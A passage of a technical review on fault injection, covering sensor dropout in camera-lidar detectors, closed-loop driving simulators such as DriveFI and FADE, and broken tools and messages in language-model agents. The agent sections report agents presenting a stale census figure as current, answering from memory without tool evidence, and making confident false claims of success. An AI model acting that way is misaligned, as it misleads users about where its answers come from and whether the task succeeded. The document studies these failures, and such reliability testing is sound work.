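The simplest remedy is to remove sensors at random during training. For each training example, the software randomly keeps both inputs or removes one, while the correct answer stays the same. The model then has to find the objects with whatever input remains, so it can no longer rely on the lidar for all its distance estimates.

*Cross Modal Transformer* (2023), which introduced CMT, compares the model with and without this training. The training raised CMT's score from 0 to 38.3 mAP with cameras alone and from 48.7 to 61.7 with lidar alone. With both sensors working, the score also rose slightly, from 69.1 to 70.3.

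Training on other faults can hurt accuracy more. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned MVX-Net on a mixture of clean recordings and all their simulated faults. Its average score rose from 44.3 to 49.1 under camera faults and misalignment, but fell from 61.0 to 59.4 on clean data and from 26.4 to 24.6 under lidar faults. They kept some of the training data clean because an earlier attempt with faults in every example had significantly reduced accuracy on clean inputs.

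Models trained with sensor dropout still lose much of their accuracy without lidar. *MambaFusion* (2026) dropped sensors with 15% probability during training, and its model kept 85% of its mAP without cameras but 67% without lidar. *Robust Multimodal 3D Object Detection via Modality-Agnostic Decoding and Proximity-based Modality Ensemble* (2024) attributes CMT's loss to the model's inability to extract scene geometry from images. Some loss is unavoidable because no training method can fully restore lidar's direct measurement of distance.

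Removing a whole sensor may also prepare a model poorly for partial faults. *CCF* (2026), which tests detectors in conditions that differ from their training data, found only limited gains from removing a whole sensor. Hiding different parts of the scene from the camera and the lidar worked better, since the model could fill each gap from the other sensor. Hiding the same parts from both brought little benefit, and the shape of the hidden areas hardly mattered.

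### Marking an input as missing

A blank image is not the same as no image. The model receives a block of zeros, which could also mean a very dark night, and still processes it. In a transformer, the type of network behind CMT, the decoder computes a weighted average of all input features. The weight of feature i is

weight(i) = exp(score(i)) / sum of exp(score) over all features

Suppose two useful lidar features have a score of 2 each and eight blank camera features have a score of 0 each. Since exp(2) is about 7.4 and exp(0) is 1, the blank features together get 8 / (8 + 14.8), or 35% of the weight, and dilute the lidar information. If the software marks the camera as missing, it can set those eight scores to minus infinity, which makes their weights exactly zero and leaves the full weight to the two lidar features.

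This only works if the model receives a signal that the camera has failed. A broken cable is easy to detect, but a frozen frame looks like a normal image, and an image from a muddy lens still contains some information. Benchmark software has a record of which sensor it removed, but a car on the road needs a monitor to detect the failure.

### Routing to separate decoders

MoME, a model by Park and colleagues, selects lidar, camera or both separately for each part of the scene. It has three decoders, one for lidar features, one for camera features and one for both. Like CMT, it starts with a fixed set of queries, each of which is a candidate object at a certain position. A small additional network, the router, sends each query to one of the three decoders.

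The team first trained the three decoders on complete inputs. It then froze them and trained only the router, removing the lidar in a third of the examples, the cameras in another third and nothing in the rest. The correct choice is known for every example. If the lidar is missing, the router should pick the camera decoder.

For each query, the router uses only the lidar and camera features near the query's position, so it can use both sensors for the area in front of the car and only the cameras for the area behind it. When the simulated lidar covered only the front third of the circle around the car, the router sent 38% of the queries to the combined decoder and 62% to the camera decoder, close to the actual split of one third with lidar and two thirds without. The router was trained without any partial faults.

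MoME scored higher than CMT, which already uses dropout training, by 4.2 points of mAP without lidar, 1.9 without cameras, 6.7 with the narrow lidar and 0.9 on clean data. Running time rose only from 270 to 274 milliseconds. These gains are useful but much smaller than the 38 points that CMT gained from dropout training when lidar was missing. Dropout training is therefore the obvious first step, and routing makes most sense for partial faults.

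The router's local view was essential. With a router that used the whole scene at once, MoME kept a smaller share of its clean score under faults than CMT did. Another variant ran all three decoders and kept the most confident answer, but the decoders' confidence levels were not comparable, and the clean score fell to 33.4. This variant kept 113% of its clean score under faults only because that score was so low, so such ratios can be misleading.

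The router responds much less to poor data than to missing data. In fog and snow it sent 95% to 99% of the queries to the combined decoder, about as many as in clear weather. With mud on the lenses it sent 81% there, and MoME scored 65.6, slightly below the 67.2 of SparseFusion, which has no router and detects nothing when the lidar fails.

### Simulated and real sensor anomalies

All these scores come from simulated faults. *S2R-Bench* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tries to check such simulations against real data. The team drove about 700 km in Beijing during one winter and recorded snow, fog, glare, blurred images and sensors knocked out of alignment by bumps. They trained detectors on clean recordings, then tested them on the real anomalies and on simulated ones from four public toolkits, including Robo3D, a collection of simulated lidar faults and bad weather.

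Scores in real and simulated weather often differed widely. A camera-only detector scored 7.9 for cars in real fog but 22.7 to 30.6 with the three toolkits that add fog to images. A lidar-only detector scored 54.1 in real light snow but 15.1 to 33.2 in simulated snow. The simulated fog therefore seems to have been too mild for the camera, and the simulated snow too harsh for the lidar.

However, the real and simulated anomalies come from different scenes. Several simulated faults gave the lidar detector the same score of 33.2, presumably because they hardly changed the data, so 33.2 is probably close to its score on the clean scenes. Real snow can't have improved the lidar, so the snowy scenes were probably easier. The best match that Wang and colleagues report for a camera-lidar model with Robo3D has a similar weakness. The model's score under simulated glare was only 6.5% above its score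 under real glare, but it was identical to its score under simulated tunnels and misalignment, so the simulation may have hardly changed the data.

*S2R-Bench* is therefore good evidence that a simulated score can't simply replace a real one, but it doesn't show how large the error is. Measuring that would require recording the same street with and without the fault. The benchmark also doesn't include lost sensors. A blank input is probably the easiest fault to simulate realistically, as long as the broken camera really delivers zeros. Mud, snow and glare are much harder to simulate, and a simple check for missing data is of little use in detecting them.

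### End-to-end driving models and robots

Some newer driving models compute the car's path directly from the sensor data, without first producing a list of objects. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026) argues that methods for the loss of a whole sensor suit these models less well when the fault is local, such as a water droplet on a lens or an obstruction blocking one wedge of the lidar's view. This fits the results from *CCF* and MoME's local router.

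*PriorEye* (2026) gives the driving model stored images of the same place as a backup that does not depend on the car's own sensors. In one scene with heavy simulated mud on the cameras, the ordinary model failed to plan a safe path, while the model with stored images stayed in its lane. Because the stored images can be wrong, *PriorEye* also tests the model with images from about 500 metres away. In the example shown, these images hardly changed the model's path. Both results are single examples, so they don't give a failure rate. Stored images can't show a pedestrian who is crossing the road now.

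Robots that handle objects have a similar problem. They often use one camera on the wrist and another that views the whole scene. *La-JEPA* (2026) compared dropping only the wrist camera with dropping either camera while training a robot model for LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks. Dropping either camera raised the two reported scores from 11.4 to 43.8 and from 42.0 to 67.1. It also nearly doubled the average number of missing images per example, from 0.10 to 0.19, so the gain may partly come from more dropout rather than from also dropping the second camera.

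*Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss* (2026) moved the test to a real two-armed robot with three cameras. The robot plans its movements in short chunks, and the software hid all three images in a random 10% of these chunks. The fault was still simulated, and it was a clean one in which the model receives no image data at all. The tests in normal conditions used five trials per condition. Even five successes out of five would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 45%, by the same calculation that gives 0.1% for 3,000 injections.

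## Searching for dangerous sensor faults in a driving simulator

Detection scores from recorded drives don't show whether a car with a faulty sensor would crash, because the recorded car follows the same path whatever the model detects. A real car acts on the model's errors, so an error can fade or grow. If the software misses a pedestrian in a single frame, it usually corrects the mistake in the next frame, before the car has moved far, but if it misses the pedestrian for two seconds, the car may get too close to stop in time.

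### Closed-loop testing

In closed-loop testing, the driving software's commands affect the sensor data it receives next. A simulator computes the street scene and the car's sensor data. A fault injector alters the data before they reach the driving software, which processes them like real sensor data and outputs steering, throttle and brake commands. The simulator then moves the car and computes the next sensor data from its new position. Meanwhile, a separate program records a safety measure, such as the distance to the nearest object.

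Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, used such a loop to test two driving systems of the time, Nvidia's DriveAV and Baidu's Apollo 3.0. Their safety measure is

safety margin = distance to the nearest object in the car's path − stopping distance

The car is safe as long as the margin is positive. The same rule applies sideways, where the edge of the lane counts as the nearest object.

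In one example, a car is travelling at 33.5 metres per second (about 120 km/h) when another car changes into its lane and cuts the margin from 20 metres to 2. At that moment, a fault raises the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6, and the car crashes. A rough calculation shows why the timing matters. If the car brakes at 5 m/s², its stopping distance is v²/10, or about 112 metres. Driving 0.3 m/s faster adds 2 metres, which uses up the whole margin. Before the lane change, the car would have had to go 3 m/s or so faster to use up the margin.

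Errors often fade because the software recalculates its commands many times per second and keeps track of objects it has already seen. In one DriveAV run, the injector corrupted the throttle in 30 consecutive frames, and the software later braked to lose the excess speed. In an Apollo run, an equally long throttle fault began when too little time was left to stop, and the car entered an unsafe state. *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* (2025) reports the same pattern for a simulated engine, which tolerated a delayed sensor signal for the first two minutes but violated a safety requirement later in the run.

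### Why random injection finds so little

Jha and colleagues defined 41 types of fault, such as "throttle at maximum", "obstacle disappears" and "lane disappears". A typical Apollo scenario has 2,400 frames, which gives 98,400 combinations of fault and moment. At nine minutes per simulation, testing every combination in that one scenario would take 615 days.

Random sampling is the usual solution, but 5,000 random injections over several weeks produced no hazards. These injections seem to include 2,400 tests that flipped bits in the graphics processor running DriveAV. About 1.9% of those flips silently changed a driving command, and 7.35% made the software crash or hang.

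A fault is dangerous only if it affects an influential variable when the margin is small and something is in the way. In one Apollo scenario, no other vehicle was in the car's lane, and the guided search described below found no dangerous fault among the 98,400.

### Bayesian fault injection

Jha and colleagues built DriveFI, a tool that predicts which faults are dangerous before simulating them. It uses a Bayesian network, a graph in which arrows run from causes to effects and each arrow has a probability.

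The team recorded the software's variables in simulated drives, some without faults and some with random faults. The faulty drives were necessary because certain variables hardly change in normal driving. The network's arrows follow the flow of data through the driving software, from detected objects to commands and from commands to the car's speed and heading, as well as from one time step to the next. Each variable is modeled as a weighted sum of the variables that feed into it, plus random variation. The team estimated the weights by fitting the network to the recordings.

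Next, the tool goes through a fault-free drive frame by frame. For each fault type, it sets the affected variable to its faulty value, cuts the arrows that lead into that variable, and predicts the car's speed, heading and position one step later. Without the cut, the model might infer from a faulty high throttle value that the road ahead is clear, because high throttle mostly occurs on an open road in normal driving. Cutting the arrows keeps the pedestrian where the recording has them, so only the consequences of the throttle value change.

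The tool calculates the new stopping distance from this prediction. It keeps a fault only if the margin was positive before the fault and is zero or negative after it. The team then simulates only those faults.

In three Apollo scenarios, DriveFI selected 561 faults in less than four hours. Simulating them took about 54 more hours, and 460 of them (82%) led to a hazard, meaning the car came within a metre of an object ahead or left its lane. All 460 occurred in 68 of the 7,200 frames, mainly when the software had just registered a pedestrian or the car was starting to brake. Losing the lane markings was also dangerous in turns with no car ahead to follow.

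The throttle value was the most frequent target, with 24% of the selected faults. The obstacle type reported by sensor fusion accounted for 15%. DriveFI never selected the obstacle type reported by the camera alone, presumably because fusion can correct it. Most of the selected faults are wrong values inside the software, so the study is better evidence about internal errors than about lost cameras or lidars.

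The paper's headline speed-up of 3,690 times comes from dividing 615 days by four hours. But the four hours leave out 54 hours of simulation, and the 615 days cover only one of the three scenarios. Correcting both gives a speed-up of about 760 times, not counting the time taken by the drives that supplied the training data.

The comparison with random injection is also less clear than it looks. The three scenarios had 295,200 possible faults, at least 460 of them hazardous, so 5,000 random picks from that list should have included about eight hazardous faults. Many of the random injections were therefore probably milder faults, such as the bit flips.

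The team could not simulate every fault that DriveFI rejected, so nobody knows how many dangerous ones it missed. By contrast, BinFI's search for critical bits could be compared with an exhaustive campaign. The DriveFI paper also describes 95% of the hazards as accidents with a pedestrian, but the median closest distance was 0.32 metres, so some may have been near misses.

### Camera and lidar faults in Apollo

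In *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025) inject faults into the sensor data instead. Their tool, FADE, simulates 16 camera faults and eight lidar faults. Some represent damage, such as a broken lens or a lidar knocked out of position. Others come from the surroundings, such as mud, glare or laser pulses from another car's lidar.

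Each fault has adjustable parameters. For rain on the lens, they include the length, angle and transparency of the streaks. Where a streak covers a pixel, the simulated value is

pixel = t × original value + (1 − t) × random noise

where t is the transparency. A value of t near 1 barely changes the image, while a value near 0 replaces the pixel with noise.

For each fault, the team generated 100 traffic scenarios on highways, on city streets and at intersections. FADE starts with a golden run of each scenario and continues only if Apollo drives correctly. It then tries four random versions of the fault and improves them with a genetic algorithm, which recombines and slightly changes the best versions. A version scores well if it shortens the time to a possible collision or pushes the car far from its fault-free path. The search stops when the best four versions stay the same for three generations.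 A fault counts as causing a violation in a scenario if more than five of the versions tried made the car break a safety rule.

The table shows the average number of scenarios with a violation over ten repetitions.

| Scenarios with a violation (out of 100) | Camera faults | Lidar faults |
|---|---|---|
| 75 to 100 | None | Tilt (95), displacement (91), electromagnetic interference (87), rain or snow on the sensor (86), signals from other lidars (79) |
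| 50 to 74 | None | Strong light (66), lost beams (61), circuit noise (51) |
| 20 to 49 | Broken lens (34), colour noise (33), overexposure (28), covered lens (26), blur (25), mud (25), snow (23) | None |
| Below 20 | Rain (10), colour shift (9), ice (3), dust (2); tilt, displacement, brightness change, internal dirt and mist (all below 1) | None |

The sensors differed most clearly when tilted. A tilted camera hardly ever caused a violation, but a tilted lidar caused violations in 95 scenarios. Apollo uses the lidar to measure distance, so tilting it puts every object in the wrong place, while the lidar can compensate for small errors in the camera's position. This is consistent with the behavior of the fusion models that detect nothing without lidar.

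FADE combines faults only if they have a common cause. Strong light that dazzled the camera and the lidar at the same time was especially harmful, because neither sensor could compensate for the other.

Violations include collisions, blocking traffic, speeding, running a red light and failing to reach the destination, and the published counts combine all of these. For example, a reddish colour shift made Apollo mistake a green light for a red one and stop at the intersection, which counts the same as hitting a pedestrian.

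The counts also depend heavily on how the faults are simulated. When Tian and colleagues ran the same search with simulated faults from an older benchmark, misaligned sensors caused violations in 52.5 scenarios instead of 95.9, and excessive brightness in 9.6 instead of 28.1. The team concludes that FADE is better at finding violations, but a simulation that causes more violations is not necessarily more realistic.

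To check the results, the team tested five of the faults on a real vehicle running Apollo. They covered part of the lens with paper, put confetti on it to imitate mud spots, tilted or moved the lidar, and shone a powerful flashlight at both sensors. They used cardboard boxes in place of other road users. For each fault, the team picked ten violations from the simulation and tried to reproduce them. They repeated this selection five times. On average, they reproduced 60% of the violations with a covered lens, 62% with confetti, 82% with a tilted lidar, 80% with a displaced lidar and 92% with strong light.

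Few studies of simulated sensor faults include such a physical check, but the check used only cases that had already failed in simulation. It therefore shows how often the simulator raised false alarms, not how often it missed real dangers. Cardboard boxes may also be harder or easier to recognise than pedestrians.

### Lost and noisy signals in Autoware

*Simulating the Effects of Sensor Failures on Autonomous Vehicles for Safety Evaluation* (2025) injects a small, fixed set of faults rather than searching for them. It connects CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, to the open-source driving software Autoware. In each fault, a sensor either stops sending data, which the paper calls a "silent failure", or sends very noisy data. For the lidar, severe noise means errors of 2% to 10% of the measured distance, or 1 to 5 metres for an object 50 metres away.

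Each fault began at one of five places on a city route (the start, a stop sign, a right turn, a pedestrian crossing or an intersection without signals) and lasted until the end of the run. In 25 runs with normal sensor noise but no injected faults, the car always completed the route.

| Sensor | No data | Severe noise |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar | 5 collisions in 5 runs | 5 stops without a collision in 5 runs |
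| Gyroscope (measures turning) | 5 completed routes in 5 runs | 17 collisions, 6 departures from the lane or route and 7 timeouts in 30 runs |
| Accelerometer | 5 completed routes in 5 runs | 5 completed routes in 5 runs |
| Orientation signal | 5 completed routes in 5 runs | 5 completed routes in 5 runs |
| Satellite positioning | 5 completed routes in 5 runs | 5 completed routes in 5 runs |

The lidar and the gyroscope show opposite patterns. Without gyroscope data, Autoware could still work out the car's heading by matching lidar points to a stored map, but noisy gyroscope data went into the estimate and made the car swerve. A monitor that discarded the noisy data would probably have prevented most of these collisions.

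With severe lidar noise, the car stopped, which the researchers count as a safe failure. When the lidar data stopped altogether, the car kept driving until it hit a vehicle or a pedestrian. This is worrying because missing data is one of the easiest faults to detect, requiring only a timer that detects when messages stop arriving. According to the paper, Autoware has health checks that can slow or stop the car when a sensor drops out, but they evidently didn't prevent these collisions.

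The camera did not work in the version of Autoware that the researchers used, so the lidar was the only sensor that could detect obstacles. A car with working cameras might have done better. Satellite positioning may matter more on an open highway, where the lidar has few buildings to match to its map. The researchers ran each combination of fault and place only once, except for the noisy gyroscope. Repeated gyroscope runs often ended differently even when the fault began at the same place, so a single run is weak evidence.

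### From simulated violations to road risk

A simulator can make a fault look more or less dangerous than it would be on a real road. *Simulating the Effects of Sensor Failures on Autonomous Vehicles for Safety Evaluation* used random noise with a bell-shaped distribution, but rain and snow also make a lidar lose points or report false ones. The paper also names dirt, ageing hardware and the reactions of other drivers as gaps, and treats its results as a guide to the relative importance of faults, not as a prediction for real roads. Wang and colleagues' comparison of real and simulated weather also supports this caution. *FaultGene* (2026) describes a hardware-in-the-loop setup, which connects physical computing hardware to the simulated world, and injects sensor delays, misalignment and bit flips. This makes the computing side more realistic, but the traffic and weather are still simulated.

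It is also unclear how often the injected faults happen in service. DriveFI's faults include extreme values, such as full throttle in a single frame at the worst moment. FADE's faults have plausible causes, but it searches for the most harmful version of each, and the scenarios always include other road users whose paths overlap with the car's. A count of 95 therefore means that the search found enough harmful lidar tilts in 95 of the 100 scenarios, not that 95% of cars with a tilted lidar would crash.

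A crash rate requires more information:

crashes per mile = sum over all faults of (occurrences per mile × probability of a crash when the fault occurs)

None of the three studies measures how often the faults occur per mile. To estimate the second factor, a study would need traffic situations and degrees of severity in the proportions found on real roads, and would have to count only crashes.

The missing frequencies can change which fault matters most. Suppose, as an invented example, that a lidar gets knocked out of line once in a million miles and mud covers a camera lens once in a thousand miles. Even if FADE's counts were true probabilities of a violation, the tilted lidar would cause about one violation per million miles and the muddy lens about 250, although the muddy lens's count in the simulator is only about a quarter as high.

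## Breaking the tools of language-model agents

A language-model agent usually learns about the outside world from the replies of the tools it calls, such as a flight search or a database query, so a broken tool affects it much as a broken sensor affects a self-driving car.

### How an agent calls a tool

A language model only produces text, so it can't run a tool itself. Developers give it the task and a list of tools, describing each tool and the arguments it accepts. To search for a flight, the model writes a structured request with the tool's name, the two cities and the date. A program called the agent framework sends the request to the tool and adds the reply to the text the model reads next. The model then makes another request or writes its final answer.

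The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a vendor-neutral standard for how agent frameworks communicate with tools. An MCP server offers one or more tools, and any agent with an MCP client can call them in the same format. This makes MCP convenient for fault injection, because one program between the client and the server can break any MCP tool for any agent that uses the protocol.

A failed tool differs from a failed sensor in two ways. An agent can repeat a request or try another tool, while a car has only the sensors it carries. A language model also retains a great deal from its training, so it can write a fluent answer without any tool output. The fusion models in an earlier section detected nothing without lidar, but an agent without its tools may still produce a normal-looking result.

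### Five ways a reply can go wrong

Suppose a user asks for the current population of India, and a working tool would return 1.43 billion for 2024.

| Fault | What the agent receives | What can reveal the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | "Access denied" | The message itself |
| Delay | The right figure, 30 seconds late | A clock |
| Dropped reply | Nothing | A time limit in the framework |
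| Malformed result | A list or an unknown field instead of a number | A format check |
| Plausible wrong value | 1.21 billion, from the 2011 census | The year in the reply, or a second source |

The model can't detect a dropped tool reply while it is waiting, because it only runs when the framework sends it new text. The framework therefore needs its own timer, like one that detects when a lidar has stopped sending data. A tool that returns an old census figure resembles a camera stuck on one frame, because both supply outdated data.

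The census example comes from *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026), which tested five agents on 120 scenarios. Three of the five presented the 2011 figure as current, although the tool's reply included the year. The published scores add up to a pass rate of 92% on tests with timeouts, error messages, refused permissions or changed formats, but only 48% on tests with stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty replies. To pass a timeout test, an agent has to acknowledge the problem and not invent a figure. Mazumder and Lia suggest treating the findings as a hypothesis, because there were only ten scenarios per fault type and they wrote the bad-data scenarios themselves.

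### How MCP-Injector alters a reply

*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) presents MCP-Injector, a program that sits between the agent and its tools. It acts as an ordinary MCP server to the agent and as an ordinary client to the real server, so neither needs changes.

For each tool call, the injector first reads the tool's name and arguments. It then picks a fault based on a list of probabilities, any fault already active, and a random-number generator with a fixed seed. Next, it either forwards the request and alters the reply, or returns an error or nothing without contacting the tool. Finally, it logs the fault. The table shows the six fault operators and their shares of the fault mix, calculated from the paper's counts.

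| Operator | Effect | Share of the mix |
|---|---|---|
| Minor mistake | Changes a character in about 8% of the words | 1.4% |
| Incorrect output | Replaces about 35% of the words with random values of the same type | 13.7% |
| Invalid output | Converts the reply to the wrong data type | 4.0% |
| Explicit error | Returns an error message | 71.2% |
| Delayed response | Holds the reply for 30 seconds | 1.5% |
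| Silent drop | Never replies | 8.2% |

None of these operators reliably produces an error as plausible as the old census figure. Randomly replacing a third of the words will often leave obvious nonsense, except in replies that are mostly numbers. MCP-Injector is therefore better for testing how agents handle the loss of a tool than how they handle subtly wrong output.

### A fault mix drawn from bug reports

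To choose the share of each kind of fault, the team collected bug reports and proposed code changes from 1,774 open-source MCP projects. Filtering left 57,240 discussion threads, which GPT-4o sorted by type of failure and persistence. Of these, 42,411 described no failure and about 1,000 were unclear. The shares are based on the remaining 13,824 threads, of which 91.3% described permanent faults, 8.0% intermittent ones and 0.75% transient ones.

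This is a sounder basis than a mix that researchers invent, but bug reports don't measure how often tools fail in service. Few developers, for example, report a timeout that disappeared on the second attempt. Iannillo and colleagues acknowledge this bias and call their mix a stress profile.

The injector makes the mix of faults even harsher by applying a permanent fault, once picked, to every later call in the run, whichever tool the agent tries. A bug report about one broken function can therefore lead to the loss of every tool. In the experiment, 99.5% of the 1,905 injected faults were permanent, and only 9 were transient or intermittent.

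### The 1,350 runs

The experiment used 25 tasks, each with its own MCP server, from unit conversion to questions about national parks. The team tested two open-weight OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B (about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters), each with three agent frameworks: the one supplied with the MCP-Bench test suite, OpenAI's Agents SDK and LangChain. They ran every combination three times under each of three conditions: no injector, an injector that changes nothing, and an injector with the fault mix. This gives 25 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,350 runs. A smaller language model, GPT-4o mini, scored each completed run five times on a scale from 0 to 10, and the team used the median.

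The injector that changed nothing had no clear effect on the scores, so it could serve as the golden run. With faults, the average task score fell 60%, from 8.08 to 3.23. Runs that timed out or crashed scored zero, but they explain little of the drop, because the score still fell 57% among runs that completed both with and without faults.

In 55 of the 450 runs with the fault mix, no fault occurred, either because the agent called no tool or because an intermittent fault never became active. Leaving these runs out increases the loss to 67%. The number of faults in a run hardly mattered, presumably because most of the damage occurred when the first call and every later call failed.

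### How much of the loss was avoidable?

A rough calculation suggests that much of the loss was unavoidable. Permanent explicit errors make up 65.6% of the mix and permanent dropped replies another 7.0%, so about 73% of the draws leave an agent with no usable reply. An agent that scored zero in all those runs and its normal 8.08 in the rest would average 0.27 × 8.08, or about 2.2. The measured average was higher, at 3.23, partly because some agents never called a tool and others answered from memory. The 60% drop therefore reflects the tasks' dependence on tools more than poor fault handling by the agents.

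The scoring also penalises honesty. In a task that required Google Maps, an agent told the user that it couldn't reach the search tool and offered to try another approach, and it scored 0.0 on every measure. That reply is probably the best an agent can give when every tool is down, and it would have passed a timeout test in *AgentCheck*. Another agent lost access to a list of upcoming AI conferences and answered from memory. It scored 9.4 for the task and 9.8 for its use of tools. A model's memory is a risky source for upcoming events, though Iannillo and colleagues consider the answer accurate.

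The team also looked for answers without tool evidence, which it defined as completed runs that scored at least 4 for fulfilling the task but less than 2 for appropriate tool use. There were 27 such runs with the fault mix (6%), including 17 in which the agent called no tool. In one of them, the larger model converted units from memory and scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task and 1.2 for tool use. There were also 21 such runs with the inactive injector and 16 without an injector, so the agents mostly did this regardless of faults. The conference answer doesn't meet the definition because its tool score was too high, which suggests that the true number is larger.

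When the team gave credit for fulfilling a task only if the tool score was at least 2, the loss on that measure rose from 58% to 63%. This change removes some of the credit for answers from memory, but still gives none for an honest report of failure. A fairer test would first establish whether the task is still possible with the fault, then give credit for completing it if it is possible or for saying so if it isn't.

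### Does a larger model tolerate faults better?

The paper's subtitle claims that increasing a model's scale does not make it more fault tolerant. With faults, the 120B model completed 91.1% of its runs and the 20B model 95.6%. This difference of 4.4 points could be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.2 to 9.3. About half of the gap was present without faults, when the 120B model completed 96.9% of its runs and the 20B model 99.1%.

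Completion is also a poor measure of fault tolerance, because a run counts as complete if the agent gives any answer, even an invented one or an apology. Nearly all of the larger model's incomplete runs hit the 3,000-second limit. Both models ran on the same desktop computer, where a larger model is usually slower, so the gap in completion rates may partly reflect speed. When the 120B model finished, its answers scored somewhat higher than the smaller model's, at 3.68 compared with 3.26.

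The better comparison is the share of its fault-free score that each model kept. The estimated effect of model size on this share was almost exactly zero, but the confidence interval runs from −0.39 to 0.37. The agents kept about 40% of their score on average, so an interval this wide is compatible with the larger model keeping far more or far less than the smaller one.

The experiment also gave a better model little chance to show an advantage. The tasks were so easy that the two models scored almost the same without faults, and no model, however capable, can get live data from tools that never work. Iannillo and colleagues limit their claim to these two models, which come from the same family. Their result is reasonable evidence that a larger model can't make up for missing tools, but weak evidence about whether larger models are better at noticing a wrong value or recovering from a brief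 outage.

The paper also suggests that the framework matters more than model size. Agents built with LangChain lost about 0.9 points less than those built with the MCP-Bench framework, but the confidence interval almost includes zero. After a failure, agents in the MCP-Bench framework switched to a different tool 68% of the time. This usually led to another broken tool, though switching would be sensible if only one tool had failed.

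### Brief tool faults in ReliabilityBench

ReliabilityBench, which applies chaos engineering to agents, uses much shorter faults. At its medium setting, it disrupts about 17.5% of tool calls with timeouts, rate limits (the tool rejects requests that come too quickly), incomplete replies, changed formats or stale data. Many of these faults disappear if the agent tries again.

Each task has a required end state, so a program can check the result without a language model as a judge. After a flight booking, for instance, the program checks whether the right reservation is confirmed under the right passenger's name. A confident but false claim of success fails this check, and so does an honest report of an outage, because the flight is still not booked.

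Gupta tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, both now old, on scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. In a separate comparison of fault types, agents succeeded in 98.75% of runs with timeouts, 97.5% with incomplete replies, 96.25% with a mixture and 93.75% with rate limits. Each figure comes from 80 runs, so one run failed with timeouts and five failed with rate limits. Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most harm, but a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

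The gap between the 96% success rate and the 60% loss with MCP-Injector is probably due mainly to how long the faults last, since retrying doesn't help when a tool stays broken for the whole run. The tasks and scoring also differ, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of fault duration alone.

Gupta also reports that a simple agent that alternates between reasoning and acting recovered from 38 of 47 faults, and one that also reflects on its mistakes recovered from 35 of 52. These counts include only faults that produce an error message. They exclude incomplete replies, which are harder to notice and can still cause the task to fail.

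### Faults in the model's own replies

*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that can inject faults into calls to the language model and messages between agents, as well as into tool calls.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) built AgentChaos to alter the language model's own replies. Most agents reach their model over the internet, so its replies can arrive late, empty or cut short, just as a tool's can. In the car example, this is a fault in the driving software rather than in a sensor. AgentChaos has 65 settings, which combine faults such as server errors, timeouts and truncation to 30% of the reply's length with different durations, from a single call to every call.

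On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the faults reduced the share of problems solved at the first attempt by 18 to 49 percentage points, depending on the system, when the model was Claude Sonnet 4.5. These losses are averaged over the fault settings. According to the table on the project's web page, MapCoder, in which several agents work one after another, lost the most with all four models tested (46 to 49 points), but the order of the other three systems changed with the model. This contradicts the page's claim that the systems rank the same with every model. EvoMAC, which revises its programs repeatedly, lost the least with Claude and the second most with the other models.

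Truncation caused the largest losses, yet attempts to diagnose it were correct only 4.3% of the time. A server error is obvious and the framework can retry, but the first third of an answer may look complete. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) is a separate project, although its benchmark, AgentChaosBench, has a similar name. It provides 275 recorded runs for testing such diagnoses, with all traces of the injection removed so that a diagnosis has to rely on the system's behaviour.

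### Lost and damaged messages between agents

In systems with several agents, each agent also depends on what the others report. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) disrupted the messages between agents in 100 tasks, including web shopping, software repair and office work. The faults included lost, late, outdated, altered and incomplete messages. In the simplest workflow, a planner sends a request to a worker, the worker gathers evidence, a verifier checks it, and a final agent decides.

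Of 15,882 runs in which a fault took effect, 80.2% failed. Some of these tasks would have failed anyway, so a better measure uses only tasks that succeeded without a fault. In the simplest workflow, about 97% of those failed once a fault was injected. A second workflow, in which a supervisor directs the worker, did no better. In a third, which also sends the worker's evidence directly to the final agent, 37% to 62% failed, depending on the model.

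How much the additional route helps depends heavily on where the fault occurs. When the worker's message to the verifier was lost, the third workflow succeeded about 67 percentage points more often than the others. When the fault came before the two routes split, the difference was below one point. In a smaller test, faults on both routes caused all 18 runs to fail, which is the common-mode problem from the fallback formula.

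Some agents recovered by looking up data again. In 110 runs of two workflows on one set of website administration tasks, the researchers deleted a reply that the worker needed. The worker later received another table of data in 82 of these runs, and 74 of those succeeded. The other 28 runs all failed.

### Where the studies agree and differ

| Study | Where the fault enters | Duration | Test of success | Main result |
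|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iannillo and colleagues | Tool reply | Usually the whole run | Score from a language model | Score falls from 8.08 to 3.23 |
| Gupta | Tool reply | Mostly brief | Required end state | 96.25% success with mixed faults |
| AgentChaos | Model reply | One call to all calls | Problems solved | 18 to 49 points lost on HumanEval with Claude |
| Zhou and colleagues | Message between agents | One step of the workflow | Task result, often with required evidence | 80.2% of faulted runs fail |

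All four studies report that the choice of model matters little. Zhou and colleagues found that changing the model rescued at most 4.5% of failed runs, while changing to the workflow with the additional route rescued 19% to 27%. That comparison favours the workflow, because the additional route bypasses many of the injected faults. However, *AgentCheck* found that the model does matter when tools return bad data. Given the same tool replies, its weakest agent passed 13 of 40 such tests and its strongest passed 29. This is probably because a better model can use a clue in the reply, such as the year of a census, but no model can recover information that never arrives.

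The studies agree more closely on which faults are hard to notice. In Zhou and colleagues' study, 20.7% of the failures with complete records were silent. The share was 76.2% for incomplete messages and 26.3% for altered ones, but zero when the worker's evidence was lost or late. This fits the poor diagnosis of truncated replies in AgentChaos and the weak results with bad data in *AgentCheck*. Gupta's 97.5% success rate with incomplete replies is the exception, though those faults affected only some calls, and a later call could return the full reply.

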